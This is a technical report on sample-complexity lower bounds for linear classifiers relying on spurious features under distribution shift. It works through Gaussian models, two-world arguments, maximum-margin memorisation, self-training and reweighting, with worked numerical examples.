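# Lower bounds on the data a linear classifier needs to avoid spurious features under distribution shift

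## The data model, the measures of error and what a lower bound says

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an input's features and predicts one of two labels from the sign of that sum. Training adjusts the weights to fit labelled examples. A feature is core if its relation to the label is the same in training and in later use, and spurious if it agrees with the label in most training examples but may stop agreeing afterwards. Such a change between training and use is called a distribution shift, and a classifier that puts weight on a spurious feature can fail badly after one. A family of theorems establishes when a learner must fail in this way, and how much data, and what kind, it would need to avoid failing.

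The usual example is an image classifier that relies on the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows that CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text labels, can recognise a water ouzel (a river bird) from the water around it. Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs of each of 33 kinds of object and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 new settings. CLIP's accuracy was 23.78 percentage points lower on average on the 33,000 edited images than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for a few classes to more than 50 points for a few others. Some of it may come from the editing itself, and Agarwal and colleagues warn against blaming every error on the background. They attribute only about 9% of CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet photographs to the background, and 47% to confusion between look-alike classes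 such as siamangs and chimpanzees.

Spurious features are a more serious problem in medical imaging, where a classifier can link a disease to the scanner or protocol that produced the image. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) raises this concern about current vision-language models. Engineers often freeze such a model and train only a light classifier on its features, which is one reason to study the linear case separately.

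### The Gaussian model

A model from Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, has both kinds of feature and little else. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given y, the input x is a list of d numbers with a normal distribution whose mean is

y(μc + θμs)

and whose variance is σ² in each direction, independently. The vector μc is the core direction and μs the spurious direction. They are orthogonal, with lengths rc and rs. The number θ lies between −1 and 1 and sets the spurious correlation: at θ = 1 the spurious feature points the same way as the label, at θ = 0 it is pure noise, and at θ = −1 it points the opposite way. Each value of θ defines an environment, for instance one hospital with its own scanner.

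Suppose a classifier has weight vector w and predicts the sign of w·x. It errs when y(w·x) is negative. Multiplying by y cancels the label in the mean, so y(w·x) is a normal variable with mean w·μc + θ w·μs and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The probability that it falls below zero is

error at θ = Q((w·μc + θ w·μs)/(σ‖w‖)).

Here Q(t) is the Gaussian tail probability, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Q(0) is one half, and Q shrinks as t grows. Multiplying w by any positive constant leaves the error unchanged, so only the direction of w matters.

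The robust error is the highest error over all θ from −1 to 1. The fraction inside Q is linear in θ, which puts the worst case at one end of the range, and the robust error comes out as

Q((w·μc − |w·μs|)/(σ‖w‖)).

If the spurious term |w·μs| is at least as large as the core term w·μc, the robust error is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing.

Many papers use the term "groups" where Wald and colleagues use "environments". *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) gives every example a label y and a spurious attribute a, which is either +1 or −1. In the majority group a = y, and in the minority group a = −y. These groups are the two extreme environments, θ = 1 and θ = −1, mixed into one training set. The minority fraction π is the share of examples with θ = −1. The average error is then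 (1 − π) times the error at θ = 1 plus π times the error at θ = −1, and the worst-group error is the larger of the two errors. For a classifier of the form above, the worst-group error equals the robust error, because the error is largest at one of the extremes of θ.

Sagawa and colleagues also let core and spurious features have different noise levels. Dividing each block of features by its own noise level restores the single σ without changing any prediction, but it changes the length of w, which matters when training favours short weight vectors.

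### What unlimited data leads to

Suppose rc = 1, rs = 2 and σ = 1. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) chose these strengths in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* to resemble Waterbirds, an image dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Suppose also that there are infinitely many training examples, all from θ = 1, so the learner knows the training distribution exactly.

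When two normal distributions have the same spread, the logarithm of the ratio of their densities is linear in x. Here it equals 2(μc + μs)·x/σ², and the most accurate classifier for the training distribution predicts its sign, so the best weights point along μc + μs. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive the same direction for a learner that minimises the usual logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), when minority examples are almost absent. They apply the model to the features inside a deep network, assuming that these features have the same covariance in every group.

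With the core feature first, the weights are (1, 2), and their length is √5. At θ = 1, the fraction inside Q is (1 + 4)/√5, about 2.24, and the error is 1.3%. At θ = −1, the fraction is (1 − 4)/√5, about −1.34, and the error is 91%. For a classifier that uses only the core feature, the fraction is 1 at every θ, so the error is 16% in both environments.

More data from θ = 1 cannot help, because the calculation already assumed infinite data. The distribution at θ = 1 depends on μc and μs only through their sum, so the data cannot distinguish the core part from the spurious one. Dropping the spurious feature would also raise the error on the training distribution from 1.3% to 16%. The combined classifier remains more accurate than the core-only one under a mild shift, down to θ of about 0.31.

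Garg and colleagues show that no weighting does well both in the training environment and under shift. Subtracting |w·μs| can only lower the numerator, and w·μc/‖w‖ is at most rc, so the robust error of any linear classifier is at least Q(rc/σ). Equality requires w to point along μc. In the example, the minimum robust error is 16%, and a classifier must give up 14.6 points of accuracy in the training environment to reach it.

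Adding a small share of minority examples leaves the error on that group high. With π = 0.05 and still unlimited data, the linear classifier with the lowest average error has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.89. It misclassifies 1.9% of the majority group and 72% of the minority group.

Reweighting solves the problem at this point by multiplying the training loss of minority examples so that each group counts equally. Flipping the sign of the spurious weight then swaps the two groups and doesn't change the total loss. The logistic loss is convex and has a single minimum here, so the spurious weight must be zero at that minimum.

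| Training distribution | Best weights (core, spurious) | Error at θ = 1 | Error at θ = 0 | Error at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 only | (1, 2) | 1.3% | 33% | 91% |
| 5% minority examples | (1, 0.89) | 1.9% | 23% | 72% |
| Groups of equal weight | (1, 0) | 16% | 16% | 16% |

### Classifiers that fit every training example

Real learners have n examples, and the standard method is empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the weights with the lowest average loss on the training set. If the number of features d is at least n, and noise enters every feature, the n input vectors are linearly independent with probability 1. Some w then gives every example a score of exactly 1 on its correct side, whatever the labels are. A model with more weights than training examples is overparameterised, and a classifier that makes no error on its training data is an interpolating classifier. Such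 a classifier can memorise an example by fitting noise peculiar to it, which doesn't help on new examples. The last row of the table is therefore little reassurance in practice, because when the weights can fit every example, the training loss on the minority group can go to zero without any use of the core feature.

Infinitely many weight vectors interpolate the same data, so a theorem about training needs to specify which one training produces. The margin of w is the smallest value of y(w·x)/‖w‖ over the training examples. If w classifies every example correctly, the margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the closest example. The maximum-margin classifier is the w with the largest margin. Up to scale, it is also the shortest w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 for every example.

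When gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most training, minimizes the logistic loss on separable data, the weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, even though maximizing the margin is not an explicit objective. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) builds on this known result. Wald and colleagues divide the margin by σ√d, roughly the length of a typical input, to keep values comparable as d grows.

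### Which classifiers a bound covers

A lower bound on error is a minimum that error cannot fall below, and its meaning depends on which classifiers it covers. Buna and colleagues prove lower bounds of three different scopes for a single data model, which makes them easy to compare. The model has two Gaussian classes, no spurious feature and some randomly flipped labels. They measure excess error, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier.

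For the maximum-margin classifier, the excess error is at least of order 1/log n when the number of features grows like n log n. This lower bound applies only to that classifier, so a different estimator might avoid it.

In this case the same lower bound holds with high probability for every interpolating classifier, so the learner has to give up fitting the training data perfectly to avoid it. The main theorem of Wald and colleagues has this form too, and it does concern spurious features. In settings that they construct, a learned classifier that separates the training data with a prescribed margin has, with 99% probability, a robust error of at least one half. In the same settings, another algorithm that does not always separate the data can get its robust error arbitrarily close to zero.

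A minimax lower bound is a floor on the error that the best possible algorithm has on the worst problem in a given class. Every algorithm has at least this much error on some problem in the class, but that problem may differ from one algorithm to the next. No such floor can hold for a single fixed problem, because an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the right weights for that problem would beat it. For a covariance whose variances decay exponentially from one direction to the next, the minimax floor of Buna and colleagues falls like (log n)/n, and gradient descent matches this rate if it stops at the right time. Their stopping rule depends on the length of the optimal weight vector, which is unknown in practice, so the result proves that the rate is attainable but does not provide a ready-to-use procedure. Getting the worst-case error below a minimax floor requires more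 data, different data, or an added assumption that removes the hard problems from the class.

### From an error floor to a sample size

The simplest way to prove a minimax lower bound is to pick two data distributions, P0 and P1, such that no single classifier does well under both. If an algorithm succeeded under each, its output could be used to identify which distribution produced the data. The proof then has to show that n examples are too few to tell P0 and P1 apart reliably.

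The total variation distance TV(P0, P1) measures how far apart the distributions P0 and P1 are. It is half the integral of |p0 − p1|, where p0 and p1 are their densities, and also the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A rule that guesses between P0 and P1 can make two kinds of error, whose probabilities add up to at least 1 − TV(P0, P1), so one of them is at least ½(1 − TV(P0, P1)). This is Le Cam's two-point inequality, which *On Bayes Risk Lower Bounds* (2014) recovers as a special case of a more general bound.

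Total variation (TV) is awkward to compute for n examples at once. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p0/p1) under P0, is much easier because its value for n independent examples is n times its value for one. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then gives a floor of ½(1 − √(n·KL/2)), where KL is now the divergence for a single example. The same factor appears in the lower bounds of *Sliced Orlicz-Wasserstein* (2026) for the different task of estimating a whole distribution.

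This floor vanishes at n = 2/KL, so it is weak when the learner wants a very small chance of failure. Balanov, Bendory and Edidin (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Weak-Signal Latent-Variable Models*, also use a second inequality, in which the two error probabilities add up to at least ½exp(−n·KL). If neither may exceed δ, then 2δ ≥ ½exp(−n·KL), and rearranging gives

n ≥ log(1/(4δ))/KL.

That is a lower bound on the sample complexity, which is the smallest n at which the best algorithm fails with probability at most δ even on its worst problem.

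A small example shows how tight the bound is. It has one weak core feature, with rc/σ = 0.1, whose sign the learner does not know. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ², here 0.2²/2 = 0.02. With δ = 0.05, the bound requires at least 81 examples. The natural method, taking the sign of the sum of y·x over the examples, has error probability Q(0.1√n) and needs 271 examples to reach the same δ. The bound is therefore too low by a factor of a little over three, but it scales correctly, since halving the feature's strength quadruples both numbers. Balanov and colleagues prove a general version of this scaling, in which two distributions that first differ at order r in a signal strength β take on the order of 1/β^(2r) samples to tell apart; the example has r = 1.

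Other floors convert to sample sizes in the same way, by setting the floor equal to the error one is willing to accept and solving for n. The answer depends heavily on how fast the floor falls as n grows. Ignoring constants, (log n)/n falls to 0.1 at 36 examples and to 0.05 at 90. The floor for interpolating classifiers, 1/log n, falls to 0.1 at about 22,000 examples and to 0.05 at about 485 million. This is the sense in which Buna and colleagues find that interpolation can need exponentially more data. If a floor does not fall with n, no finite sample can bring the error below it.

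## Two features that agree on most of the training data

The simplest lower bound that holds for every algorithm needs only two features, each equal to +1 or −1, and two possible worlds. In world A, the label always equals the first feature, so the first feature is core and the second is spurious. In world B, the label always equals the second feature, and the roles are reversed. Inputs have the same distribution in both worlds. The two features disagree in a fraction π of the inputs, and these examples form the minority group in either world. The argument below uses Le Cam's two-point method and was derived for this report, not taken from a paper.

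### A floor from two worlds

Suppose that none of a learner's n training examples belongs to the minority group, which happens with probability (1 − π)ⁿ in both worlds. Both features then equal the label in every example, so the training data have the same distribution in world A as in world B, and the learner's choice of classifier cannot depend on which world it is in. But minority inputs have opposite labels in the two worlds, so the classifier is right about each one in exactly one world, and its minority error rates in the two worlds add up to 1.

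Averaged over all training sets, the two expected minority errors therefore add up to at least (1 − π)ⁿ, and the larger of them is at least

½(1 − π)ⁿ.

A simple algorithm achieves this lower bound exactly. If the sample contains a minority example, the algorithm picks the feature that matches that example's label. Otherwise, it picks one of the two features with equal probability.

The same result follows from the total variation (TV) distance. For a single example, the distance between the worlds is π, because they differ only on minority examples and never overlap there. *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary* (2021) uses the general inequality 1 − TVₙ ≥ (1 − TV₁)ⁿ, where TVₙ is the distance for n examples, and here the two sides are equal. KL divergence is more convenient, but it is infinite in this problem because a labelled minority example that is possible in one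 world is impossible in the other, so Pinsker's inequality gives no lower bound.

Setting the floor equal to an acceptable error ε and solving for n gives n ≥ ln(1/(2ε))/(−ln(1 − π)).

| Minority fraction π | Examples for an expected minority error of 5% | Examples for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 3,911 |

With 230 examples and π = 0.01, about 10% of training sets contain no minority example, and the coin toss then goes wrong half the time. The expected error of 5% therefore reflects a one-in-twenty chance of misclassifying the entire minority group, not a classifier that misses one minority example in twenty. When that happens, the average error is still only 1%, so a validation set from the same source would show little sign of the failure.

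### Why the count grows as 1/π

For small π, −ln(1 − π) is close to π, so the required n is close to ln(1/(2ε))/π. Majority examples carry no information about which world is the real one, so the learner can only guess until it draws its first minority example, which takes 1/π draws on average. For a 5% error, the expected number of minority examples in the sample must be about 2.3, whether π is 0.05 or 0.001. Reweighting does not reduce the required n, because a sample without minority examples has none to upweight.

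At π = 0 the floor is one half, however large n is. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates this case with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background are both perfect on the training distribution, so held-out data from that distribution cannot distinguish them. The two would label a cow in the desert differently, so a single labelled picture of one is enough to tell them apart.

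DivDis trains a network with several output heads, all of which must fit the labelled data, and pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled test inputs towards statistical independence. It then asks for labels on the inputs where the heads disagree most, and keeps the most accurate head. The unlabelled inputs only show where the heads disagree, so choosing between them requires labels. In 2022 experiments with perfectly correlated features, DivDis with 4 labels from the test distribution outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

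### Agreement by chance

A feature can also track the label by accident. A balanced binary feature that is independent of the label agrees with all n training labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and disagrees with all of them with the same probability. A learner that can flip the feature's sign can use either case, so the feature fits the training data perfectly with probability 2^(1−n). An irrelevant feature is in effect a spurious feature with a minority fraction of one half, so a few examples are usually enough to rule it out.

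There may be many such features. Among D independent ones, the expected number that look perfect is D·2^(1−n), which stays above 1 until n reaches 1 + log₂D. With 1,000 irrelevant features and 11 examples, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 62%. Getting that chance below 5% takes 16 examples, and with a million features it takes 26. Because a thousandfold increase in the number of features requires only ten more examples, chance agreement takes far less data to overcome than a real correlation with π = 0.01. It is also easier to detect, because an accidental match is right only half the time on fresh data from the same source.

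Chance correlations matter most in small groups. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) studies a rare class with n examples and a common class with k times as many. (The minority here is a class, not the group in which a spurious feature disagrees with the label.) An irrelevant binary feature takes the same value on all n rare examples with probability 2^(1−n), which is 1 for n = 1 and 1/512 for n = 10.

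Examples of the common class can rule out such a feature, because it takes each value in about half of them. Each additional example helps less, though, and features that seldom occur in the common class, such as a copyright tag on a photograph, are an exception. Hackstein and Bender also tested this on image classifiers, with training batches balanced between the classes. The table gives the classifiers' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, in per cent. The first two tasks use photographs of faces, and Camelyon17 uses images of tissue from several hospitals.

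| Task | 100 rare, 1,000 common | 100 rare, 3,000 common | 200 rare, 2,000 common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 77.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| Male or not | 80.1 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.7 |

Tripling the common class helped a little on two tasks and hurt slightly on the third. Doubling both classes used fewer images in total and helped much more on all three. The models are deep networks, and the simple formula does not predict their scores, but the pattern fits the view that performance is limited mainly by having too few examples of the rare class.

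Their remedy adds information from outside the training set. An image generator alters a picture just enough to change the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then supplies the correct label. If the true label has not changed, the classifier was relying on a spurious feature, and the altered picture goes into further training as a counterexample, much like a labelled minority example. With 100 rare and 1,000 common examples, adding 1,000 generated pictures raised the score on the smiling task from 77.6 to 89.6. The teacher in these experiments was another classifier trained on better data, so the result depends on already having a reliable source of labels.

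### What sparsity adds

Another way past a lower bound is to rule out some of the alternatives in advance. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, assume that the true rule depends on at most k of the D features, and that the learner considers only rules of this kind. Their guarantee requires a number of examples of order

(V + k log D)/ε,

up to a further logarithmic factor in ε and the allowed failure probability. Here V is the VC dimension of the rules on k features, meaning the largest number of points that such rules can label in every possible way. With high probability, every k-feature rule that fits the training data then has error at most ε on the test distribution as well. The condition is that the training and test distributions agree on all the features used by the true rule or the learned one. On every other feature they may differ arbitrarily.

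Whether the learned rule and the true rule disagree on an input depends only on the features they use. Those features have the same joint distribution in training and at test time, so the probability of disagreement is also the same, and a classical generalisation bound completes the proof. Not knowing which features matter adds a k log D term, the same logarithmic growth as in the calculation for chance agreement.

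The condition has to include the features of the learned rule. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a set of cat and dog photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. A rule that outputs the right animal when the pixel is red and the wrong one when it is yellow fits the training data perfectly but fails on every test picture where the pixel is yellow. If "cat or dog" counts as a single feature, restricting the learner to one feature excludes this rule, because the rule needs two.

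Sparsity does not distinguish world A from world B, since each of their rules uses one feature. A second theorem of Aaronson and colleagues addresses such cases by allowing the training distribution to cover the test distribution only partly on the relevant features. The required sample then grows by a factor of about 1/r, where r measures the overlap. Roughly, r is the smallest ratio of an event's probability in training to its probability at test time, over events that are not too rare at test time. If all test examples come from the minority group, the event "the features disagree" has probability π in training and 1 at test time, so r = π. The required sample therefore again grows by a factor of about 1/π, and at π = 0 the theorem gives no guarantee.

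Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates, and rotating the inputs can spread a single feature over all the coordinates. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions instead of a few coordinates. But every linear classifier depends on just one direction, that of its weight vector, so this assumption doesn't exclude any, and the number of samples needed grows in proportion to D instead of log D.

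The learner must therefore favour sparse weights in the given coordinates, which many standard methods do not. A method is rotation invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs leaves its predictions unchanged. The maximum-margin classifier has this property, since rotations preserve lengths and dot products. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem in which the label is one of D features and the D possible inputs are orthogonal vectors of ±1s. After m examples, any rotation-invariant method has a squared loss of at least 1 − m/D, where always predicting zero has a loss of 1. With D = 1,024 and 100 examples, the bound is about 0.90. Such a method does equally well on every rotated copy of the problem, so it cannot favour the sparse one.

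Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studies logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. He shows that the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

Aaronson and colleagues tried this penalty on US census data for 2024, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained on California and tested on Texas, with 711 input columns. Balanced accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% when the model used about 100 columns, and was 77.3% when it used about 700. Over the same increase in columns, accuracy on held-out Californians rose from 87.5% to 87.6%. The denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. Aaronson and colleagues treat this only as an association, because they compared columns one at a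 time and the theorem concerns the columns' joint distribution.

### What unlabelled test data add

Unlabelled examples from the test distribution are often easy to collect, and self-training is a way to learn from them. A classifier trained on labelled data predicts labels for these examples, then updates its weights as if the predictions were correct. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can completely remove the classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. In the paper's linear model, the spurious feature correlates with the label in training but is Gaussian noise, independent of the label, at test time.

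The loss for an unlabelled input with score t is exp(−|t|), which is lower for more confident predictions of either sign. The score is the core contribution μ plus the spurious contribution, which at test time is noise with standard deviation σ. If μ = 2, noise with σ = 0.5 raises the average loss from 0.135 to 0.153, so training shrinks the spurious weights. If μ = 0, the same noise lowers the average loss from 1 to 0.70, so training makes the spurious weights larger. Self-training succeeds if inputs of the first kind dominate.

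Their main theorem has conditions to ensure this:

- The core features form well-separated clusters at test time, and each cluster has a single smooth peak.
- The starting classifier is already fairly accurate and confident on the test distribution. Its core weights have length at least ½, and its spurious contribution has a small variance, at most about 0.03 and possibly less, depending on the shape of the clusters.

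Under these conditions, the spurious weights fall below any chosen ε after on the order of log(1/ε) steps. The guarantee requires a number of unlabelled examples that grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies that number by 16.

The condition on the starting classifier mattered in their 2020 experiments with coloured digits. When colour agreed with the digit in 95% of the training data, self-training raised test accuracy from 82% to 91%. At 97% agreement the starting classifier was only 72% accurate, and self-training lowered this to 67%.

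Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, find a similarly sharp divide between where self-training fails and where it succeeds, in a linear model whose spurious features predict the training label perfectly. Suppose the core feature has strength γ and there are 20 spurious features with unit variance at test time. At γ = 0.4, their formula gives a starting accuracy of about 51%, and self-training ends near 50%. At γ = 1, the starting accuracy is 59%, and self-training ends close to 100%. A better start also helped in their experiments, where they used contrastive pretraining, which trains a network to represent altered copies of an input alike. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 57.0% with self-training alone, 62.4% with contrastive pretraining alone, and 67.6% with contrastive pretraining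 followed by self-training.

This success with perfectly correlated training data is consistent with the floor of one half at π = 0, because these models lack the symmetry of the two-world problem. The unlabelled inputs have the same distribution in worlds A and B, so the floor holds however many of them the learner sees. In the models of Chen and colleagues and of Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, the core feature still separates into clusters at test time, while the spurious feature forms a single cloud. The learner can exploit that difference only because the assumptions rule out a world in which the label depends on the unclustered feature.

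It is unclear how often real data look like this. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that it is hard in practice to have both an accurate starting model and a test distribution free of the spurious correlation. Unlabelled data can help very little without assumptions about how the training and test distributions are related. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports a result of Ben-David and Urner that, for a class of problems in which one labelled test example would suffice, no bound on the number of labelled training examples and unlabelled test examples needed can depend on the VC dimension alone.

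The mix of groups in the unlabelled data also affects performance. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses a regression problem in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's predicted labels. If the minority fraction is the same in the weak model's labelled data and the strong model's unlabelled data, the strong model outperforms the weak one once it has enough predicted labels. If the fractions differ, this gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can vanish even with unlimited predicted labels. Collecting a more balanced unlabelled set therefore does not necessarily increase the gain.

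### After the first minority example

With one labelled minority example, even an ordinary maximum-margin classifier needs none of this extra information in the two-world problem. Suppose world A is the real one and the spurious feature is on a larger scale, taking the values ±2. With majority examples only, the maximum-margin weights are (0.2, 0.4), the shortest weight vector that satisfies w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1. For every minority example, the label times the score is then 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the classifier misclassifies the whole group.

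One minority example in the training set adds the constraint w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 1 to the existing w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1. Adding the two constraints gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the shortest solution is (1, 0), which uses only the core feature and makes no errors in either group. The scale of the spurious feature doesn't affect this result. In principle, a single minority example is therefore enough to solve the noise-free problem, and a classifier that fails after training on hundreds of them must fail for some other reason.

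## A maximum-margin classifier that memorises the minority group

In the noise-free case, a classifier can fit a minority example only by using the core feature. With noisy inputs and enough weights, it can instead memorise the example, for instance by using the exact pattern of leaves behind one bird. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier can then depend on the spurious feature and memorise the minority group, even with hundreds of thousands of training examples.

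### The model and the theorem

Each example again has a label y and a spurious attribute a, which agree only in the majority group. Its input consists of N + 2 numbers:

- a core feature, normal with mean y and variance σc²
- a spurious feature, normal with mean a and variance σs²
- N noise features, each normal with mean 0 and variance σn²/N, which carry no information about y or a

Because of the division by N, the squared length of an input's noise part is close to σn² however many noise features there are. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost orthogonal. The classifier can therefore memorise an example by placing weight along its noise vector, which changes that example's score and hardly affects any other.

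Let n be the number of training examples and m the number of minority examples among them. The theorem has five conditions:

- The minority fraction π is at most 1/2001.
- There are at least 100 minority examples.
- The core feature is noisy, with σc² ≥ 1.
- The spurious feature is nearly clean, with σs² ≤ 1/(16 ln(100(n − m))).
- The noise vectors are not too long, with σn² ≤ (n − m)/360,000.

Under these conditions, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability for every N above some threshold N₀. The second half of the theorem covers a model without noise features (N = 0). If π = 1/2001, σc² = 1 and σs² = 0, logistic regression with reweighting then has a worst-group error below 1/4 as the numbers of majority and minority examples go to infinity.

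The constants require a minority share of at most 1/2001 and at least 100 minority examples, so the dataset must contain at least 200,100 examples. At that size, σs can be at most 0.061, which makes the core feature at least 16 times as noisy as the spurious one. A classifier that uses only the core feature still does well, again with an error of 16% when σc = 1.

### Comparing the lengths of two solutions

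The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on its correct side, so the proof compares the lengths of vectors that meet this condition.

Suppose for simplicity that the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal and all have squared length σn². If the core and spurious features leave an example's score short of 1 by an amount s, a weight of s/σn² along its noise vector makes up the difference. That adds s²/σn² to the squared length of w. With weights wc on the core feature and ws on the spurious one, the total is

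wc² + ws² + (sum of squared shortfalls)/σn².

The smallest case the theorem covers has 100 minority examples, 200,000 majority examples and σc = 1. If the spurious feature is noiseless, a classifier with ws = 1 and wc = 0 gives every majority example a score of exactly 1, so it doesn't need to memorise any of them. Every minority example scores −1, a shortfall of 2, and memorising all 100 adds 400/σn² to the squared length.

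With ws = 0, the classifier depends on a core feature whose noise is as large as its signal, so many examples in both groups fall short of the margin. The best core weight is about 0.68, which leaves an average squared shortfall of 0.46. Over 200,100 examples, memorising these shortfalls adds about 92,000/σn² to the squared norm. Using the spurious feature and memorising the minority group adds about 1/230 as much.

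Sagawa and colleagues prove both estimates with constants that allow for slightly overlapping noise vectors and some noise in the spurious feature. They construct a solution with wc = 0 whose squared length is at most about 1.7 + 6.8m/σn². Every solution with ws = 0 has a squared length of at least about 0.13n/σn². The squared length needed thus grows with the number of minority examples if the classifier uses the spurious feature, and with the total number of examples if it avoids it. At a fixed minority fraction both grow linearly with n, so collecting more data with the same mix does not reverse the comparison.

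### From lengths to an error rate

The maximum-margin classifier can use both features at once, so comparing two extreme solutions is not enough to determine how it behaves. The full proof covers every mixture by bounding how many majority examples the classifier can memorise.

1. The constructed solution with wc = 0 puts a ceiling on the squared length of the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest solution. That ceiling is about 1.7 + 6.8m/σn².
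2. An example counts as memorised if its own noise vector contributes more than 0.9 to its score. Each memorised example adds at least 0.81/σn² to the squared length, so the classifier can memorise at most about 8.4m majority examples. Because the majority group is at least 2,000 times larger than the minority group, this is about 0.42% of it. The proof rounds the figure up to 0.5%.
3. The remaining 99.5% of majority examples must get a score of about 0.1 or more from the core and spurious features together. This combined score has mean wc + ws and standard deviation D = √(wc²σc² + ws²σs²). To be positive so often, its mean must be at least 2.51D, after a small allowance for sampling error.
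4. On a new minority example, the combined score has mean wc − ws and the same standard deviation. Since σc ≥ 1, D is at least wc, and so ws − wc = (wc + ws) − 2wc is at least 2.51D − 2D = 0.51D. The mean therefore lies at least 0.51 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, which gives an error of about 69%. The new example's own noise hardly matters, because it is nearly orthogonal to the noise vectors of the training examples.

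One step of the published proof needs a small repair because it assumes that no example's spurious feature differs from a by more than 0.2. At the largest σs that the theorem allows, 0.2 is 3.3 standard deviations, and about 200 of the 200,100 examples would exceed it. With 99% probability, all the examples are within 0.36. Using that limit and leaving the other constants unchanged, the same steps give about 67%, just above the 2/3 in the theorem.

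The bound is far from tight. Directly minimising the squared length shows this when σc = 1, σs = 0, the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, and there are so many examples that wc² + ws² is negligible.

| Minority fraction π | Spurious weight divided by core weight | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2001 | 66 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 4.8 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 1.8 | 79% |
| 10% | 1.2 | 58% |
| 20% | 0.7 | 39% |
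| 50% | 0 | 16% |

The error stays above one half until the minority group makes up about 13% of the data. The failure is therefore much more common in this model than a threshold of 1/2001 suggests. That threshold is so low mostly because the proof is loose.

Without noise features, the classifier has only two weights and cannot memorise anything. As in the earlier case of unlimited data, reweighting drives the spurious weight to zero, while the core weight approaches 2/σc². The worst-group error approaches 16%, below the 1/4 in the theorem. But this half of the theorem applies only in the limit. For σc = 1, the formula of Sagawa and colleagues bounds the variance of the spurious weight by about 350/m. With 100 minority examples, the standard deviation could be as high as 1.9, almost as large as the core weight of 2. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the small model succeeds at the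 sample size where the large one provably fails.

### Why reweighting has no effect in the limit

The 2/3 bound applies with or without reweighting, because gradient descent reaches the same maximum-margin classifier either way when the data are separable. When an example is correctly classified with a high score t, its logistic loss is close to exp(−t). Multiplying that loss by c gives exp(−(t − ln c)), which is the same as subtracting ln c from the score. At π = 1/2001, reweighting multiplies the loss of a minority example by 2,000 relative to a majority one, which is equivalent to subtracting ln 2,000 ≈ 7.6 from its score. Gradient descent on separable data raises all the scores without limit, so this fixed shift eventually makes no difference to the direction of the weights.

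Byrd and Lipton observed this fading effect in neural networks in 2019. Xu, Ye and Ruan explained it theoretically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the result to methods that adjust the example weights during training. If a linear model's training error goes to zero under the logistic loss and the direction of its weight vector converges, that direction must be the maximum-margin one.

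Gradient descent can take a very large number of steps to get close to the limit. After t steps the lowest scores are roughly ln t, so it would take about 10³³ steps for them to reach ten times the shift of 7.6. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) points out that convergence to the maximum margin is exponentially slow even in linear models, so reweighting can still help if training stops early. Unlike reweighting, a loss with a polynomial tail, as in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), changes the limit itself, as do the margin adjustments that *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews.

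Subsampling also changes the limit, because the classifier no longer has to give the removed examples a score of at least 1. If the learner in the earlier calculation keeps all 100 minority examples and only 100 majority ones, avoiding the spurious feature adds about 92/σn² to the squared length instead of 92,000/σn². A spurious weight of 1 still adds 400/σn², so using the core feature now adds less. Duplicating minority examples does not change the limit, since a copy adds no new requirement.

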